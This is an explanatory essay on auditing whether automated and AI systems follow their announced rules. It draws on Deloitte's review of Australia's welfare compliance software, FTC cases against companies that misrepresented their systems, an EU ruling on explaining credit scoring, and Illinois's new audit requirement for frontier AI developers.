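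An auditor who doesn't know the cause of a fault should say so, since a wrong label makes people look for it in the wrong place. For example, Deloitte objected when Australia's employment department (DEWR) used the term "IT defects" for design faults in its welfare compliance system.

### Correcting, rerunning, pausing and repaying

Correcting the code helps only people whose cases come up later, and a careless correction can do new damage, as one did in Australia. Deloitte advised DEWR to have policy staff, lawyers and programmers check every planned change, to keep a copy of the last working version, and to monitor the cases that a change affects. An auditor can also run past cases through the corrected program to check that only the faulty outcomes change.

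For past decisions, the remedy depends on whether people were competing. The agency can pay 1,040 claimants without taking anything from anyone else. But in a lottery, each corrected result takes a place from someone else, which is why the US State Department redrew its whole 2012 visa lottery.

A pause makes sense when further wrong decisions would do harm that money can't easily repair, such as an eviction. It should cover only the harmful step. For example, an agency might stop cancelling payments but keep approving new ones. Someone also has to check that the pause works. After the Australian software cancelled 45 people's payments during a pause, Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to stop the software from sending such cancellations to the agency that pays the benefits.

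Repayment works best when the operator itself identifies the people it owes, since it usually has their names and the amounts. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was sending more than $15.8 million to customers of the cash advance app Cleo AI, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026). The app used an AI risk classifier to decide how much each customer could borrow. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* explains that the FTC had accused the company of misleading customers about how much money they would get and when.

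### What the auditor can conclude

"Departures found" means that the auditor has confirmed at least one. If the report says "none found in this sample", the system may still have departed from its rules in cases the auditor didn't check, so the auditor should give the size of the sample, the list it was drawn from and the highest departure rate consistent with the result.

Sometimes the records don't show whether a system followed its rules. Deloitte wrote that assurance "cannot be provided in relation to the integrity, effectiveness, or appropriateness of decisions" made by the Australian software. A hurried reader may take this to mean that the decisions were wrong, but an operator can correctly point out that it doesn't identify any wrong decision.

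An operator that kept no logs shouldn't get a more favorable report than one whose logs revealed its mistakes. The auditor should therefore name the missing records, say which decisions nobody can now check, and report the gap as a departure if the announced rule required those records. Gaps can also make it harder for the operator to defend its decisions in court. Deloitte warned that weak oversight arrangements limited DEWR's ability to justify individual decisions to the Ombudsman, a tribunal or a judge.

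One report can reach different conclusions about different parts of a system. In the Australian case, the evidence supported "departures found" for the faults DEWR had acknowledged and "assurance cannot be given" for the rest.

### When a public agency breaks its own rule

Whether a departure from an announced rule is unlawful depends mostly on where the rule came from. If it came from a statute or regulation, a court can usually set the decision aside and make the agency decide again. In the *Accardi* deportation case, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court offered a new hearing rather than permission to stay. The same principle can disadvantage people who benefited from a departure, such as the winners of the first 2012 visa draw.

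A claimant who proves that the system departed from its announced rule may win the case and still not get the benefit. This is one reason for the auditor to report what the rule would have given each person. If the report shows that 1,040 people clearly qualified, a court has little reason to send their cases back and make them wait another year.

A due process claim is a separate argument that the person didn't get a fair procedure. It is much stronger against a secret list of names, or an appeal that can't consider new evidence, than against an arithmetic error that the agency corrects on request. Promises in a staff manual or on a website are harder to enforce, because these documents often don't have the force of law.

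### When a company's product does something else

Private companies mostly choose their own rules, but US law limits how they can describe those rules. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misdescribes its system can break the law even if no statute regulates how the system works. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, so they depend on the FTC or on state law.

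Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold a service called "Active Listening", which they said used AI to pick out relevant conversations from people's smart devices and target advertisements based on them. They also claimed that consumers had opted in. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. According to the FTC, if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have been illegal, so following the announced rule exactly would not have protected the firms from liability.

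The FTC (2026) finalized its orders against the three firms on 27 August 2026. The firms must pay a total of $930,000 for customer redress and stop misrepresenting their services. Each violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. Because the firms settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the lawyer DiResta (2026) describes how the FTC has become more selective about AI cases. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier orders and change or cancel any that unduly burdened innovation. That December, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone. But the FTC still pursues false claims about what a product does. It approved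 a final order against Workado, which had said it developed its AI-text detector using a broad range of material, including blog posts. According to the FTC, the company had trained or tuned the model mainly to classify academic writing.

This division suits regularity auditors, who can document a false description of a system but can say little about how customers might misuse it.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI systems. As DiResta summarises it, wrong answers alone would not necessarily break the law, but a company could be liable for misstating how likely they are, or for steering a system towards an undisclosed aim that users wouldn't expect. A disclosure buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. An auditor would normally rank a contract above an advertisement, but where deception is the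 issue, a prominent claim may matter more than a contrary clause in small print.

The FTC's case against Amazon depends almost entirely on a rule the company announced. The agency and 22 states sued Amazon on 31 August 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon for Deceptive Advertisement Sales*. Sellers bid in auctions to place advertisements next to Amazon's search results, and Amazon had said that the winner would pay "one cent more than the next highest bidder". With bids of $2.00 and $1.20, the winner should pay $1.21. The FTC alleges that in 2019 Amazon began adding a hidden surcharge, which it internally called a "soft reserve price". By 2024, the agency says, advertisers in the main type of auction were paying their full bid about 80 percent of the time, up from 30 to 40 percent in 2021.

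According to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*, Amazon replied that the average price per click had stayed flat in real terms and that its pricing system had saved advertisers more than $8 billion. If so, advertisers may have lost less than the FTC believes, but the reply doesn't show that the auctions followed the announced rule. An auditor with the recorded bids and Amazon's method of ranking bidders could recompute every price. The court has not yet decided the case.

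### The EU right to learn which rule applied

An auditor usually has to obtain the implemented rule from the operator. In the EU, a person affected by an automated decision can also ask for it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. She asked how the check worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her meaningful information about the check's logic. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

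In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person can demand a clear explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. "Actually applied" refers to the implemented rule, so a lender can't satisfy the request by sending its published policy if its software does something else.

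The firm doesn't have to hand over the algorithm itself. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The right to an explanation is valuable because a single refused customer can use it without an auditor or a lawsuit over the refusal itself. But the firm provides the explanation, and she can't tell whether it is true without the records that a replay would need. The right also doesn't make every departure from the announced rules illegal. Once she knows which rule the firm applied, she still needs another law, or a contract, that required it to apply a different one.

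EU law also provides for audits, most notably of online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs, which would help auditors replay decisions. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed this requirement, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

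### Auditing AI developers in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois extended the idea to companies that build the most powerful AI models. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

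Two provisions of the Act together require auditors to check whether a developer followed its own framework. Section 10(d) requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and one of those requirements, in section 10(a), is that the developer "comply with" its framework. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework therefore violates section 10 and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, though only the state's Attorney General can sue.

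The Illinois standard is looser than that of a regularity audit. The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". Suppose a developer's framework promises a safety test before every release, and the developer runs one of its twelve tests two days late. A regularity auditor would report one departure in twelve, but an Illinois auditor could decide that the delay was immaterial and leave it out.

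A more serious weakness is that the developer writes the rule. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them inside the company, but it doesn't set the level of risk at which a developer must act. A developer can write a rule such as "We apply appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to break. An auditor could check a more specific rule, such as "We release no model that scores above 50 on this test until two named executives have signed", against the list of releases, the dated scores and the signatures.

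A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. Under the Act's wording, it could apparently relax a limit on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it released the model, and that summary might reveal the change. An auditor should still ask for every version of the framework and the date each took effect.

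California and New York also regulate these developers, but there each company describes its own commitment to using outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Among US laws on the developers of such models, only the Illinois Act requires a third-party audit. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law with such a requirement, but New York City's Local Law 144 already requires independent audits of hiring tools. DLA Piper also describes a federal draft bill under which the government would license the auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

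### How to judge an audit

A reader who can't repeat an audit can still ask who did it, what they saw, what they measured the system against, whether anyone else can check the evidence, and how much of the report is public. The table applies these questions to Deloitte's review and to the audits that Illinois will require.

| Question | Deloitte's review | Audits in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | DEWR hired Deloitte to review DEWR's own system | The developer hires the auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
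| Access | Documents, interviews and software; a restricted view of older code and no live data | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
| Stated standard | Social security law and government policy, but outside Australia's auditing standards | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework, under generally accepted auditing standards |
| Reproducible evidence | Many footnotes cite unpublished interviews and documents by number | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying |
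| Publication | Public, in corrected versions | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* offers less assurance than its title suggests. According to its limitations section, the work was advisory, not an audit, and Deloitte accepts no duty of care to anyone except the Australian government. People who lost their payments can therefore read the statement but can't hold Deloitte responsible for mistakes in it.

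Deloitte issued the statement in June 2025 and replaced it on 26 September to correct faulty citations, saying that the changes didn't affect its findings. In October its chief executive wrote to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) about the longer final report, and Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) admits that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. A further corrected version of that report followed on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

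A wrong citation doesn't make a finding about software false. Deloitte's most important observation, that the system left no room for a decision the law required, agrees with what the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded from the statute and the agencies' statements. The citation errors matter more for claims that outsiders can't check. For example, Deloitte's account of the unconventional fixes in the code cites two interviews, MR18 and MR22. Readers have to trust that the firm reported them carefully, though it has apologized for a lack of care.

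The Illinois audits may have a similar problem. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and leave without copies, which protects trade secrets but makes it hard for a second auditor to repeat the first one's work. The developer must keep the full audit report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to keep the underlying evidence that long. Recording a fingerprint of each file the auditor examined would at least let a court confirm later that it was looking at the same evidence.

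A regulator could do the inspection itself, so that operators would not choose their own auditors. But many regulators have never inspected an algorithm and would need new legal powers and skills, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* points out.

### Audit-washing

Critics worry that poor audits do harm by making bad systems look safe. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this audit-washing, by analogy with companies that advertise trivial environmental measures. The FTC often settles privacy cases by requiring a company to obtain regular outside assessments. In one of the paper's examples, Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against the company in several cases, some of which suggested that it had violated federal wiretapping law.

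The German Marshall Fund considers such assessments weaker than real audits because they compare a firm with its own goals instead of an outside standard. That criticism applies to many regularity audits, including those in Illinois. It is weaker when the announced rule is a statute, because the operator didn't write it. But a company can set itself an easy goal, meet it every time and advertise the result.

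Still, a company's own promises can be expensive to break. No law required Amazon to announce that winners would pay a cent more than the next bidder, and the FTC is now suing it for allegedly charging something else. Companies need to make specific promises to win customers, and an auditor can test those promises. The criticism is strongest where nobody outside the company relies on the promise and no regulator enforces it.

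Even an honest and critical audit may change little. In 2018 Facebook, now called Meta, ordered a review of its civil rights record, led by Laura Murphy, who had worked for the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all, and nobody could make the company do more. In Illinois, by contrast, the Attorney General will receive a redacted copy of each audit report and can seek a penalty.

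The case for imperfect audits is that the usual alternative is no audit. The bias audits published under Local Law 144 were often badly done, but researchers could show this only because employers had to publish them. Deloitte's review had faulty references and was based on limited access, but Deloitte refused to vouch for a system its own client was running. The bias audits and Deloitte's review both did some good because outsiders could read and dispute them. A certificate that records a pass without giving the rule, sample or method can't be corrected this way, and an operator can use it to turn away the next auditor.
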